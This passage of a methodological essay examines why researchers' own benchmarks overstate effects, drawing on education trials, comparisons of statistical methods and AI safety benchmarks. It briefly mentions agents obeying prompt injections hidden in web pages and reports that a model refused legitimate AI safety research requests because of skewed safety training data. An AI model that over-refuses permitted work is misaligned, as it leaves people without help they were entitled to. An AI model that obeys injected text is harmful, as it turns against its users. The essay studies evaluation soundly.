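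Some models ranked near the top on one benchmark and near the bottom on another. On a scale where 1 is least safe, GPT-5.4 scored 0.04 on AgentHarm, among the best results, and 1.00 on AgentDojo, the worst possible. Grok 4.20 had the worst score on AgentHarm, 0.74, and the best on AgentDojo, 0.40. Yet the models ranked in much the same order in four of AgentDojo's five simulated workplaces. A benchmark can therefore rank models consistently even if its results predict little about other kinds of safety.

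This doesn't show that any of the four is a bad benchmark. They cover three different risks, and an agent that refuses to help a criminal may still obey instructions hidden in a web page. Ten models also tied at zero on InjecAgent, which made its ranking nearly useless. The check had complete results for only eleven models, so it could easily have missed modest agreement.

Desai and colleagues offer a better test because they compared benchmarks meant to measure the same thing. They grouped the benchmarks by concept, such as reasoning, bias or refusal, and checked for two properties that social scientists expect of a good measure. Convergent validity means that benchmarks for the same concept, such as two bias benchmarks, rank models similarly. Discriminant validity means that rankings are less similar when the benchmarks measure different concepts, such as bias and reasoning. They left out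 eight benchmarks that barely separated the leading models from the middling ones or gave unreliable rankings, and analysed the remaining 48.

Benchmarks of the same capability mostly agreed with one another, but safety benchmarks often didn't. Among benchmarks for bias, for refusal and for recognising unsafe content, correlations between pairs were frequently close to zero or negative. Desai and colleagues don't conclude that these benchmarks are badly built, because a concept like bias may cover several unrelated behaviours. But a team that reports an improvement on one outside bias benchmark can't assume that it would appear on another.

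BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, illustrates how a benchmark can measure something other than what it is labeled as measuring. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it has absorbed a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and accuracy on BBQ doesn't show which. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. A mitigation that removed the stereotype might therefore raise BBQ accuracy less than a general improvement in reasoning would.

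This problem has been known for some time. Desai and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Ren and colleagues, who found that models' rankings on many safety benchmarks closely followed a general capability score. Newer results are more mixed. Scores on several kinds of safety benchmark still correlate with capability, but some of the correlations are negative, with more capable models scoring worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour.

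How benchmarks are scored also matters. Desai and colleagues found that two benchmarks were more likely to agree if both used a judge model, and that this predicted agreement better than whether they measured the same concept. Suppose a team's own benchmark and an outside one, both graded by judge models, show that the team's mitigation works. The outside result may be weaker confirmation than it seems, because the mitigation may have changed the style of the answers in a way that judge models score highly.

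Benchmark papers also often leave out the statistics readers need to judge a result. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles on benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Even for the ten models with no failures in 50 InjecAgent cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate runs up to 7%.

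### What the number is meant to support

These are strong reasons to keep designers' measures, but much weaker reasons to believe the size of the effects they show. Doubts about outside benchmarks don't validate a designer's own. If outside bias benchmarks disagree with one another, a mitigation team's new benchmark is one more measure with an unknown relation to bias, and the team has a stake in the result.

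The two agreement studies are also limited because they compare rankings of different models, not the effects of mitigations. A mitigation could halve every model's failures on two benchmarks even if those benchmarks rank the models in opposite orders. Weak agreement between rankings should make researchers less confident that a gain on one benchmark will carry over to another, but they can only find out by testing the mitigation on several benchmarks.

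The two sides in education disagree less than they seem to. Slavin and Madden grant that treatment-inherent measures can help researchers build theories and improve a curriculum during its development. Reviews for schools have a different purpose, which Slavin and Madden compare to that of *Consumer Reports* ratings for cars and refrigerators. A head teacher reads such a review to learn how to raise achievement in mathematics, and usually has several programmes to choose from.

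Neither test in the fractions example is faulty. The 0.80 figure is right for a designer who wants to know whether pupils learned the fractions they were taught. But it would be a mistake to tell a head teacher that the programme improves mathematics by 0.80 SD if the head teacher wants to know how much it will raise state test scores, because the right figure for that is 0.10. Similarly, a team that stops agents from losing safety instructions could use its own benchmark to show that the instructions now survive on tasks like those it tested. To claim that the agents are safer in general, the team would need evidence that they also behave better on tasks it did not write.

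## What causes the gap: evidence from individual test questions

Researchers can settle part of this dispute by measuring how much a programme changes the answers to each question, not just the total score. If a programme has improved children's vocabulary in general, they should do better on nearly every word in a test. If it has only taught them three of the test's words, most of the improvement will come from those three questions. The total score could rise by the same amount in both cases, but only a general improvement would show up on another vocabulary test.

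Halpin and Gilbert (2024) built a statistical test on this idea in *Testing Whether Reported Treatment Effects are Unduly Dependent on the Specific Outcome*. They divide a programme's effect into impact and item-specific effects. Impact is the change in the underlying trait, such as vocabulary or reading ability. An item-specific effect is a change in the answers to one question beyond what the impact would produce.

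Psychometricians, who study how to measure mental traits, call item-specific effects "differential item functioning" and have mostly looked for them to make tests fairer. If women find a physics question harder than men who know just as much physics, a test maker can drop the question before anyone uses the test. In a trial, item-specific effects appear only after the programme has ended, and researchers who dropped questions at that point could choose their own result. Halpin and Gilbert therefore try to estimate the programme's impact despite unusual effects on some questions, rather than dropping those questions.

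### Impact and item-specific effects

In its simplest form, their model gives a pupil's expected score on question i as:

expected score = aᵢ × trait + bᵢ + cᵢ (treated pupils only)

- The trait is the pupil's vocabulary, say, in SDs above or below the average untreated pupil.
- aᵢ is how strongly the question depends on the trait. If aᵢ is 0.2, a pupil whose vocabulary is one SD better has a 20-point better chance of answering correctly.
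- bᵢ is how easy the question is, here the average untreated pupil's chance of answering correctly.
- cᵢ is what treated pupils gain on this question without any change in the trait, perhaps because they practised it in class.

Suppose aᵢ is 0.2, bᵢ is 0.5 and the programme has an impact of 0.10 SD. The average treated pupil's chance of answering correctly rises from 50% to 52%. If the lessons also covered this very question and cᵢ is 0.10, it rises to 62%. Dividing the rise by aᵢ puts all questions on the same scale:

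effect on question i = impact + cᵢ / aᵢ

The effect is 0.10 without the practice (0.02 / 0.2) and 0.60 with it (0.12 / 0.2).

Only the impact carries over to other tests. Another vocabulary test has different questions, each with its own values of a and b, but the pupils taking it have the same vocabulary, so the improvement of 0.10 SD should appear there too. The extra 0.50 doesn't carry over because it is specific to a question that the other test doesn't contain.

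For questions marked right or wrong, a straight line would give some pupils more than a 100% chance of success, so Halpin and Gilbert use an S-shaped curve, which they fit separately to treated and untreated pupils. A programme that improves the trait makes every question look easier for treated pupils. The effect on each question is the difference in its apparent easiness between the two groups, divided by aᵢ.

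An item-specific effect can still be a real benefit. Halpin and Gilbert cite research finding that SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant, mostly change patients' answers about mood, not physical symptoms such as appetite. This fits how the drugs act on the brain, but it means that their effect on a total depression score depends on how many of the questions are about mood.

### Comparing two averages

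Halpin and Gilbert's test has four steps:

1. Estimate the programme's effect on each question separately.
2. Take the plain average of those effects. Trials that report an effect on the total score do roughly this.
3. Compute a robust average, which resists outlying questions. The calculation starts from a provisional value, such as the median, and gives a question less weight the further its effect lies from that value. If d is the distance and k is a cut-off, the weight is (1 − d²/k²)², and beyond the cut-off it is zero. The cut-off is the distance that chance alone would exceed only 5% of the time. The weighted average becomes the new provisional value, and the calculation repeats until the value stops moving.
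4. Subtract the robust average from the plain one and divide by the standard error of the difference. Chance is an unlikely explanation for a result above about 2 or below about −2.

If the programme has the same effect on every question, both the plain and the robust averages estimate its impact, and the plain average is slightly more precise. If a minority of questions have item-specific effects in the same direction, only the robust average estimates the impact.

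Suppose a programme has an effect of 0.10 on all ten questions of a test and an extra effect of 0.50 on three of them. The total effect is then 0.10 on seven questions and 0.60 on the other three. The plain average is 0.25, but the median is 0.10. In a large trial, the robust average is also 0.10, because it gives the three outlying questions no weight. Reporting 0.25 would overstate the programme's expected effect on another test by 0.15.

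The size of the trial determines whether the researcher could detect this. If the standard error of the difference is 0.05, the difference is 3 standard errors from zero and chance is an unlikely explanation. If it is 0.10, the difference is only 1.5 standard errors from zero and the researcher can't rule chance out. Outliers are also harder to recognise in a small trial. With a standard error of 0.30 on each question, the three outlying questions would keep a little weight in the robust average, which would be about 0.12.

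Halpin (2024), in *Differential Test Functioning via Robust Scaling*, simulated tests of 20 questions and found that a study needs about 350 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference. The number needed also depends on how many questions are affected. In one of Halpin and Gilbert's simulations, with 500 people in each group, two of the 16 questions did not show the programme's effect, and the statistical test detected this only a third of the time. A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that a reported effect will carry over to other tests.

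A significant result also doesn't mean that most of the effect is an artefact. Halpin applied the method to a physics test that 371 men and 360 women took at the start of a college course. The men's lead was 1.00 SD using the plain average and 0.88 SD using the robust one. The difference of 0.11 was statistically significant, and most of the questions with item-specific effects favoured men, but nearly nine-tenths of the lead remained.

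### When the comparison misleads

The method relies on most questions being free of item-specific effects, or at least on those effects not all being in the same direction. Halpin and Gilbert prove that, in a large enough trial, the robust average converges on the value that the most questions share. Suppose six of the ten questions, instead of three, have the extra effect of 0.50. The plain average is now 0.40 and the robust average is 0.60, although the impact is still 0.10. The test would detect a difference between the two averages, but a researcher who trusted the robust average would conclude that the programme was better than the plain average suggested.

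If all ten questions have the extra effect, both averages are 0.60 and the test does not detect it. This seriously limits the test's use on designers' measures, because a designer may write every question to match the lessons. In the English vocabulary trial, for example, the children had been taught all twelve words on the researchers' list. If the lessons helped about equally with each word, the test could not distinguish that from a general improvement in vocabulary.

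In theory, the method can still work when more questions have item-specific effects if the sizes of those effects vary, because even two unaffected questions would share a value that no other question has. But the trial has to be large enough to tell the questions' effects apart. When Halpin and Gilbert simulated varying effects with 500 people in each group, the robust average still became unreliable when around half the questions had item-specific effects.

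Because of the same limitation, the method cannot settle the argument between Slavin and Madden and the defenders of designers' measures. Suppose a programme has an effect of 0.40 on some questions and none on the rest. Perhaps the programme had no impact, and pupils had seen the content of some questions in advance. Or perhaps it had an impact of 0.40, and the other questions were too remote from the lessons to show it. Halpin and Gilbert simulated both situations and got much the same pattern of results. The test can establish that a reported effect depends on the choice of questions, but researchers have to read the questions to decide which ones represent the trait.

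The method also assumes that the test measures a single trait, which researchers seldom check. Gilbert and Soland cite a review that found such a check for only 7% of 112 trial outcomes.

### What the trials show

Halpin and Gilbert applied their test to 34 datasets from 22 randomised trials, covering about 225,000 people in 13 countries. The plain and robust averages differed significantly in eight datasets, three of them from one study. Chance alone would produce about two such differences. The robust average gave no weight to questions that were clear outliers. These made up at least a tenth of the questions in 13 datasets, and there were none in 11.

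Effects in this sample were 0.30 SD larger on researcher-developed measures than on independent ones. When Halpin and Gilbert controlled for the size of the difference between the two averages, the gap fell to about 0.16 SD and was no longer statistically significant. On this estimate, uneven effects across questions account for nearly half of the gap.

But the estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the remaining gap runs from about −0.02 to 0.34, which includes both no gap and the original 0.30. Only 11 of the measures were independent, and about half of those came from a single publication on teaching in India. Halpin and Gilbert also controlled for the size of the difference but not its direction, so they treated a test on which pupils had seen some questions in advance the same as one that missed real learning.

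Their later work points more clearly towards inflation. According to the abstract of *Testing Whether Reported Treatment Effects Are Unduly Influenced by Item-Level Heterogeneity*, plain averages often overestimated the impact, and more so on researcher-developed tests. In *How Sensitive Are Treatment Effects to the Specific Outcome Measure Used?*, Halpin summarises the results as an average effect of 0.30 SD on researcher-developed measures and 0.05 SD on independent ones. He attributes 68% of the difference to item-level "bias", which would be 0.17 of the 0.25 SD. In one example, the effect is 0.157 by the plain average and 0.055 once the influence of outlying questions is removed. The one-page summary gives no margin of error for the 68%.

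Gilbert and Soland found much less. Their July 2026 analysis covers 54 effects from 32 trials, including many of the same trials. They measured how widely the effects on individual questions spread around their average, rather than comparing two averages. The spread was about twice as large on researcher-developed measures (0.20 SD against 0.10), and measures with a wider spread tended to show larger overall effects. But controlling for the spread reduced the gap between the two kinds of measure by only 0.02 SD, from 0.14 to 0.12.

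The gap fell from 0.24 to 0.15 in Gilbert and Soland's November 2024 version, which covers 45 effects from 30 trials. Between the two versions, they removed seven measures, most of them about attitudes, and added 16. The average effect on researcher-developed measures barely changed, from 0.26 to 0.24, but the average effect on independent measures rose from 0.02 to 0.10. Six of the added independent measures came from one American kindergarten trial. A few trials can therefore change both the size of the gap and the share of it that uneven effects seem to explain.

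Halpin's 68% and Gilbert and Soland's result can also differ because effects can be spread out without distorting the average. In the ten-question example, the effects have an SD of 0.23, and their plain average of 0.25 is 0.15 too high. Ten effects evenly spaced from −0.11 to 0.61 would have the same average and SD, but their median would also be 0.25 because the high and low effects balance. Gilbert and Soland's measure of spread is the same for both tests, although outliers distort the average only on the first. If lopsided effects cause the gap, controlling for spread will capture only part of it.

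The remaining 0.12 SD also shouldn't be read as impact, because it would include any advantage that is equal on every question. Such an advantage creates neither a spread nor a difference between the averages.

### Exposure, narrow scope and small samples

Pupils who have already seen the content of some questions should do unusually well on them. Gilbert and Soland think something like this fits their results best. Researchers try to write questions that match the programme, but they can't fully predict which questions will show an effect, so the effects on their tests are larger on average and vary more between questions. A few questions can strongly affect the overall result. In one of 15 trials studied by Ahmed and colleagues and cited by Gilbert and Soland, removing a single question reduced the effect by 40%.

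One of their own datasets is harder to explain. It comes from a literacy programme for American first-graders, whose researchers wrote a 24-word vocabulary test. The average effect was about 0.5 SD, but the effect on the word "settle" was more than 3 SD. Without that word, the average would have been about 0.4 SD. The researchers reported that the programme did not directly teach "settle", although an effect this large looks like the result of coaching. The children may have picked the word up from a text or a teacher, or something about the question may have favoured them. Either way, a reviewer who sorted the words into taught and untaught would have put "settle" in the wrong group.

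A narrow test might produce larger effects without any outliers, as a test made up only of fraction questions would for a programme on fractions. Gilbert and Soland looked for signs of this in two statistics, internal consistency and the range of question difficulty. Internal consistency is high when pupils who do well on some questions also do well on the others, as they often will on a narrow test. It averaged 0.75 on researcher-developed measures and 0.87 on independent ones, the opposite of what we would expect if researcher-developed measures were narrower, and it had no clear relation to effect size. The range of difficulty was somewhat smaller on researcher-developed measures but explained none of the gap.

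These statistics are a poor substitute for reading the questions. Longer tests are more consistent, and the independent measures had about twice as many questions on average. Doubling the length of a test with a consistency of 0.75 would raise its consistency to about 0.85, so length alone could account for most of the difference. Narrow scope remains a plausible cause, but the available data can hardly test it.

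Small samples are a less likely cause, at least in these trials. Effects were about 0.05 SD smaller with each doubling of the number of pupils, perhaps because small trials go unpublished when they find nothing. But the gap was 0.14 SD after controlling for sample size.

### Differences in the unit of measurement

Part of the gap might come from the spread of pupils' scores rather than from learning or coaching. An effect size can be large because pupils learned a lot or because their scores lay close together. *The Illusion of Comparability Among Standardised Effect Sizes* (Rossiter, Evans and colleagues, 2026) examined how much this matters, using 197 studies of education programmes in low- and middle-income countries. Some of the studies counted how many words a child reads correctly in a minute, which means much the same thing everywhere. One extra word per minute corresponded to 0.03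 SD in one study and 0.55 SD in another.

Two early reading programmes that used the same assessment show how this happens. In Kenya, children in the programme read 45 words per minute and the control group read 31, a gain of 14. In Uganda the gain was about 2. But the control group's standard deviation was 29 words in Kenya and 4 in Uganda, where 96% of the control children could not read any of the passage. Dividing each gain by its standard deviation gives about 0.5 in both countries, although the Kenyan children gained about seven times as many words.

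The effect size also depends on which standard deviation (SD) is used to calculate it, as it did in the English vocabulary trial. For a programme in Yemen, the effect ranged from about 0.4 to more than 1.0 depending on whether the calculation used the control group's SD before the programme, its SD afterwards or the SD of both groups together. The programme ranked 5th of 85 results when effects were measured in SDs and 58th when they were measured in words per minute.

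Tests that researchers design themselves are the most common kind in this literature, and Rossiter and colleagues consider them the hardest to compare. On these tests, one more correct answer corresponded to between 0.08 and 0.80 SD. If designers' tests tend to produce tightly bunched scores, effects measured on them will look larger even if pupils have learned no more. But Rossiter and colleagues did not compare designers' tests with independent ones, so their results show only that scaling could create a gap. Comparisons within studies, such as Wolf and Harbatkin's, don't rule out this explanation, because the same pupils can have widely spread scores on one test and bunched scores on another.

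Scaling also complicates the analyses of individual questions, because they express each question's effect in SDs of the trait among untreated pupils. If the pupils in the ten-question example were more alike, so that this SD was half as large, every question's effect would double. The plain average would rise from 0.25 to 0.50 and the robust average from 0.10 to 0.20, so the difference between them would double, as would the spread of the question effects. Large effects would then go with large differences and wide spreads, even if nobody had seen more of the questions in advance. This could explain some of the association found by Halpin and Gilbert and by Gilbert and Soland.

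Measurement error probably narrows the gap. Gilbert shows in *How Measurement Affects Causal Inference* that effects calculated from simple total scores are smaller than effects from models that allow for error, because random error adds to the spread of scores. The usual formula for the observed effect multiplies the true effect by the square root of the test's reliability. If internal consistency is a fair guide to reliability, a true effect of 0.30 would appear as 0.26 on the average researcher-developed measure and 0.28 on the average independent one. Gilbert and Soland still found a gap using models that correct for this error.

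Uneven effects across questions thus explain some of the gap, but estimates of how much range from about a seventh to two-thirds. None of these analyses separates who wrote a test from how closely it matches the lessons. To do that, researchers would have to rate how much each question overlaps with the lessons and check whether the ratings predict the size of the effect on that question. According to ECR Hub's *Statistical Methods and Sensitivity Analyses*, the US-funded project behind Halpin's work aims to divide the bias into a part explained by features of the questions and a part specific to each test. Halpin says limited access to the tests is one of the project's difficulties.

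### What alignment papers would have to publish

The same analysis of an AI mitigation would need results for each prompt, with and without the mitigation. Suppose failures on a 500-prompt benchmark fall from 150 to 60, or from 30% to 12%. The mitigation may have helped a little with every kind of prompt. Or 100 of the prompts may share one template, with failures on those falling from 95 to 5 and no improvement on the other 400. The reported drop would be 18 percentage points in both cases, so readers could tell them apart only from the results for individual prompts.

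Those results would be more useful with the prompts, or at least with labels for their template and topic, so that other researchers could rate how closely each prompt resembles the mitigation's training data. Where raw answers must stay private, Gilbert and Soland ask education researchers to publish each question's difficulty and the programme's effect on it, with margins of error. An AI team could do the same with failure rates for each prompt, without releasing harmful text.

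Prompt-level results would not be enough to fit Halpin and Gilbert's full model, though. Estimating aᵢ, how strongly a question depends on the trait, takes hundreds of test takers who differ in that trait. A mitigation paper usually includes results for only a few models, and repeated runs of the same model can't replace additional test takers.

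## Do new methods do better in their inventors' own comparisons?

Statisticians and computer scientists face a similar problem, and their case is closer to AI safety than a classroom trial is. A team that invents a method for analysing data usually chooses the datasets, rival methods and scoring rule used to test it. But anyone with the code can rerun the method on other datasets, whereas a year of lessons can't be rerun.

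*A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster, 2013) surveyed seven leading journals for papers on supervised classification, in which an algorithm learns from labelled examples how to sort new cases. Of the 55 papers that compared methods on real data, 43 introduced a new method and 12 only compared existing ones. None of the 43 concluded that the new method was worse than competing methods. Five of the other 12 found no clear winner.

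About a third of the 43 teams said their method was more accurate in general. Another third said theirs was about as accurate as its rivals but had another advantage, such as speed, and the rest claimed only that theirs was competitive. Boulesteix and colleagues admit that sorting the claims this way was subjective. Still, none of the 43 papers reported a failure, and they can't be a fair sample of what researchers try, because most researchers have more ideas that disappoint than ideas that work.

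Boulesteix and colleagues therefore ask for more comparisons that are neutral, meaning that comparing methods is the paper's main purpose, the authors are reasonably impartial, and they choose the methods, datasets and criteria on rational grounds. *Towards evidence-based computational statistics* interprets impartiality to mean that the authors have no favourite method and, at least as a group, are about equally experienced with all of them.

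### The same pairs of methods, compared again

The survey can't show whether the new methods deserved to win, because newer methods ought to be better on average. *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem by tracking the same pairs of methods across different papers. It covers methods for cleaning up raw data from a microarray that measures chemical marks on DNA. For each paper that introduced a method and compared it with an older one, the researchers looked for later papers that compared the same two methods and whose authors had invented neither.

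They found 19 such pairs. The inventors had ranked the newer method above the older one in 18 of the 19, or 95%. In the later papers, the newer method came out ahead in 49.5 of 77 comparisons, or 64%, with ties counting as half. Newer methods seemed better on average, but much less reliably than their inventors' papers suggested.

Many of the papers contained several tests. When Buchka and colleagues counted each test individually, which gave them 28 pairs, the newer method won 83% of the inventors' tests and 61% of the later ones. The gap was 22 percentage points instead of 30, partly because inventors reported some tests that their method lost, even when it won overall.

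These figures are only a rough guide. The person who extracted the results knew which papers came from inventors and expected them to be optimistic. He recorded which method won but not by how much. The comparisons also overlap, so Buchka and colleagues could not calculate a margin of error. Many of the later authors were introducing a third method, so they may not have taken much care over the two older ones.

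As with developers' trials in education, selective publication could produce the whole gap even if every team tested its method fairly. Suppose a newer method had a 64% chance of winning any fair comparison, and teams published only when their method won. Introductory papers would then report a win every time, while later papers would report one 64% of the time.

### Two teams exchange their tests

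*Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods* (Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) examines more directly why new methods look better in their inventors' own comparisons. The researchers reproduced the published results for two methods that different teams had invented for the same task. They then tested each method on the other team's study design, which they call cross-design validation.

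A study design here consists of the datasets, the competing methods and the evaluation criteria. Nießl and colleagues swapped all three at once and then separately, to find out which made the difference. They chose each method's settings before looking at the results, so that they could not favour one by accident.

They did this for two tasks. One was cancer subtyping, which uses molecular data to sort patients with one kind of cancer into groups that ideally differ in biology or survival. The inventors of a method called PINSPlus had tested it on 34 datasets against three rivals, counting the datasets in which survival differed significantly between the groups. The inventors of another method, NEMO, had used ten datasets, nine rivals and four criteria, which covered both survival and clinical features such as the spread of the tumour. Nießl and colleagues could get only seven of those nine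 rivals to run.

The other task was to find genes that are more active under one condition than another. The inventors of SFMEB and MBCdeg had mainly used simulated data, so they knew which genes truly differed. Both teams scored methods by AUC, the chance that a method ranks a gene that truly differs above one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

| Method | On its inventors' design | On the other team's design |
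|---|---|---|
| PINSPlus | First of 4, with significant survival differences in 25 of 34 datasets | No better than fourth of 8 on any criterion |
| NEMO | First or joint first of 8 on three of four criteria | First of 4, with significant survival differences in 16 of 34 datasets |
| SFMEB | First in 13 of 15 simulated settings | Last in 17 of 24 settings, clearly first in 5 |
| MBCdeg | Good, except in some settings where more than half the genes differed | Last in 10 of 15 settings, second in 4 |

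Three of the four methods did much worse on the other team's design. In its inventors' comparison, PINSPlus found more than twice as many significant survival differences as its nearest rival, but on NEMO's design it was among the three worst methods by nearly the same criterion. SFMEB's absolute scores also fell, from a median AUC of at least 0.72 in every setting its inventors used to about 0.65 in every setting from the other team.

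The combination of method and design must have mattered in the cancer subtyping results, which are hard to explain by a better method or an easier design alone. If PINSPlus were better in general, it should have done well on both designs. NEMO should have found about as many survival differences as PINSPlus on the PINSPlus inventors' design if that design were just easier, but it found 16 to PINSPlus's 25.

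In both tasks, the choice of datasets affected the rankings most. PINSPlus ranked first on survival in every combination that used its inventors' datasets, regardless of the competing methods, and ranked among the worst on datasets from NEMO's inventors. In the gene-expression task, changing the competing methods had almost no effect on either method's rank.

This surprised Nießl and colleagues for cancer subtyping, because both teams had taken their data from the same public archive. All ten cancers in the NEMO study were also among the 34 in the PINSPlus study. PINSPlus had found significant survival differences in nine of those ten, using its inventors' versions of the datasets. The teams differed mainly in how they had prepared the data. For colon cancer, for example, NEMO's inventors kept the 5,000 most variable measurements of one kind, while PINSPlus's inventors kept about 375,000.

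Unusually, the inventors of NEMO, the method that held up, tested it by adding it to their own comparison of existing methods, published a year earlier. They therefore could not have picked datasets or criteria after seeing which ones suited NEMO, although they could have adjusted NEMO to suit the datasets. The same people created the method and the test, yet the result survived, so shared authorship alone did not make it fragile. That fits the idea that the harm comes from fitting a test and a method to each other, but one method can't establish it.

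### Innocent reasons for a fall

Nießl and colleagues describe two ways in which partiality could make a method do better in its inventors' own comparisons. Inventors may choose a study design that suits their method, or they may keep adjusting the method until it suits the design. Nießl and colleagues do not accuse any of the four teams of rigging a test, and they doubt that partiality explains the whole difference. A method could also do worse in other people's tests for reasons unrelated to partiality.

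One possible explanation is that inventors are more expert in using their own methods. Nießl and colleagues ran PINSPlus on the new data with its default settings, whereas its inventors might have rescaled the data first. The team also tried other values of MBCdeg's most important setting. These did not help, but an expert might have found a better one.

Another is the field of application, the kind of problem a method is for. SFMEB's main attraction is that it doesn't need normalisation, a step that makes samples comparable before analysis. Its inventors tested it on simulated data where that step can easily go wrong, but it had less chance to stand out in the other team's simulations. MBCdeg was tested on simulations with only one sample per condition, which its inventors had never said it could handle. In both cases, the difference lies in how well the simulations overlapped with the method's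 field of application, not in who designed them.

Mistakes don't always favour the inventors. SFMEB's team used software whose default option sometimes reported one minus the correct AUC. This raised only the rivals' scores, so SFMEB's lead was larger than its inventors had claimed.

Inventors do have a motive to find good results, though. In her thesis, Christina Sauer, who published the experiment under the name Nießl, quotes a sentence from a later preprint by the MBCdeg team. They explained that they had claimed high performance, as other papers on new methods do, because journals mostly won't publish a method with no advantages. The sentence is not in the final version of their article.

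### Telling the explanations apart

Sauer's thesis, *Optimistic bias in the evaluation of statistical methods* (2025), describes a convincing test for partiality. Several impartial teams would each repeat the original study, keeping its research question but making their own reasonable choices about everything else. They would know each method as well as the original authors did. If the original result were systematically more favourable than theirs, partiality would be the likely cause.

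Repeating a comparison once isn't enough, because results vary a lot even between impartial designs. Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, reanalysed a neutral comparison of 13 methods for predicting patients' survival. They varied which of its 18 datasets to include, how to measure performance, what to do when a method failed to run and how to combine the results. According to Sauer, almost any of the 13 methods could reach nearly any rank in at least one of the 288 combinations of these choices. A method that drops from first to sixth on one new design may therefore have dropped only because that design suits it less.

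Smaller checks could narrow down the cause. If inexperience with the method is the cause, its performance should recover when its inventors set it up on the new data. If the field of application is the cause, the method should do well on fresh datasets from the field its inventors had in mind. If it still does worse on those datasets, even with settings its inventors chose, they probably fitted the method and the original test to each other.

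Both checks are difficult in practice. Papers seldom define a method's field precisely, so inventors can object that a disappointing dataset lies outside it. As Sauer points out, the people who know a method best also tend to like it, so it is hard to find evaluators who are both expert and impartial.

### Published defences under one standard test

An older example from AI research involves image classifiers, which can make mistakes when someone makes small, deliberate changes to a picture. By 2020 many teams had published defences against such changes, typically reporting robust accuracy, the share of test pictures the classifier still gets right despite them. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) remeasured robust accuracy for 49 models from recent papers, using the same standard test and settings for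 all of them.

Of the 49 models, 48 had lower robust accuracy than their original papers had reported. The median fall was about 4 percentage points, but 13 models fell by more than 10 points and eight of those by more than 30. One fell from 64% to zero. The only model that didn't fall scored 0.03 points higher than reported. Croce and Hein also tested nine models whose defences had a random component, and all nine did worse than reported, seven by more than 10 points.

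More recently, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that published defences for language models did not hold up on re-evaluation either.

These falls are not directly comparable with those in cancer subtyping, where the datasets caused the drop. Croce and Hein tested the image classifiers on the same public collections of pictures as the original teams, but searched harder for failures. A weak test makes a defence look stronger than it is whoever runs it, so an outsider using the original teams' procedures would presumably have obtained similarly inflated figures. Inventors may have less reason than outsiders to look for a harder test, but Croce and Hein's results can't show how often that was why the original tests were weak.

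Croce and Hein also had a stake in the outcome, since they had devised the standard test and wanted to show that it was effective. Their stake matters less than it would for most measures, because anyone can check whether a classifier gets a particular picture wrong.

### How much of this is authorship

The evidence that inventors' comparisons make new methods look better is stronger than the evidence that authorship is the reason. Buchka and colleagues found a large gap, but only for one specialised kind of data analysis, and selective publication could explain it. The cross-design experiment avoids comparing the conclusions of different papers, but it covers only four methods, each on one new design. If each method were equally likely to do better or worse on a new design, there would be a 31% chance that at least three of the four did worse. Drops from first place to last are harder to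 explain by chance, but a poor fit between the method and the new data could cause them even if the inventors were impartial.

We also can't tell from this evidence how much to subtract from a mitigation's reported effect. Buchka and colleagues counted wins, and the cross-design results are mostly ranks, so neither can be converted into a percentage of unsafe answers. Researchers could get more relevant figures by testing two safety mitigations on each other's benchmarks in the same way. Until they do, the work on algorithms is mainly a reason to check how a team chose and prepared its prompts and how thoroughly it tested for failures, as well as who wrote the benchmark.

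## How a safety fix and its authors' benchmark come to match

An honest team can inflate its own result in at least five ways, each of which a check could expose. Its benchmark may share templates with the training data, or contain only prompts that the model failed before the mitigation. The team may have picked the best of many versions of the mitigation, or used a judge model that favours the style of response the mitigation produces. The mitigation may also have taught the model to recognise the test.

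### Shared templates

A team can produce prompts in bulk by writing a template and filling in the details, or by asking a language model to write them. If the training data and the benchmark come from the same process, many test prompts will look like training prompts.

Suppose 80% of the authors' prompts resemble the training data, but only 10% of the prompts in an independent benchmark do. The mitigation cuts failures by 40 percentage points on similar prompts and by 5 points on the rest. The measured gains are then:

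authors' benchmark: 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 5 = 33 points

independent benchmark: 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 5 = 8.5 points

The gap of 24.5 points is the difference in overlap (0.7) multiplied by the difference in gains (35 points). It disappears if either difference is zero, so a mitigation that works equally well on every prompt would show the same gain on both benchmarks. The extra 35 points on similar prompts are a crude version of the item-specific effects that Halpin and Gilbert estimate for test questions.

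The smaller figure, from the independent benchmark, may be too low. If 30% of users' conversations resemble the training data, the mitigation will cut failures by 15.5 points in use, which is more than that benchmark shows.

Models do learn to react to the surface features of safety training data. Anthropic's April 2026 risk assessment for its model Claude Mythos Preview describes refusals of legitimate requests for help with AI safety research. The company traced them to an imbalance between its safety datasets for agents, which had led to refusals of prompts with certain stylistic features. This habit did visible harm when the requests were legitimate, but it would have looked like a success on a benchmark whose harmful prompts had the same style.

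A team can test whether templates explain a gain by rewriting its test prompts in a new format while keeping the requests the same. If the gain shrinks, the model has learned something about the format. The team can also report gains separately for prompts close to the training data and prompts far from it. Anthropic tries to avoid the problem by not building training data that closely copies its alignment evaluations.

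### Keeping only the prompts that failed

A team that wants a difficult benchmark may run the untreated model once on a large pool of prompts and keep the ones it fails, since prompts it already handles safely leave no room for improvement. But a model's answers vary between attempts, so some prompts get into the benchmark only because the model happened to fail them on that run.

Suppose the pool has 1,000 prompts. The model fails half of them with probability 0.6 and the other half with probability 0.2. The number it should fail on one run is:

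500 × 0.6 + 500 × 0.2 = 300 + 100 = 400

The team keeps these 400. If it runs the same model on them again, with no mitigation at all, the expected number of failures is:

300 × 0.6 + 100 × 0.2 = 180 + 20 = 200

The failure rate on the kept prompts was 100% when the team selected them and 50% on the second run. A team that used the first figure as its baseline would report a 50-percentage-point improvement from a mitigation that did nothing. If the mitigation halved the chance of failure on every prompt, the team would report a fall from 100% to 25%, although the true fall was from 50% to 25%.

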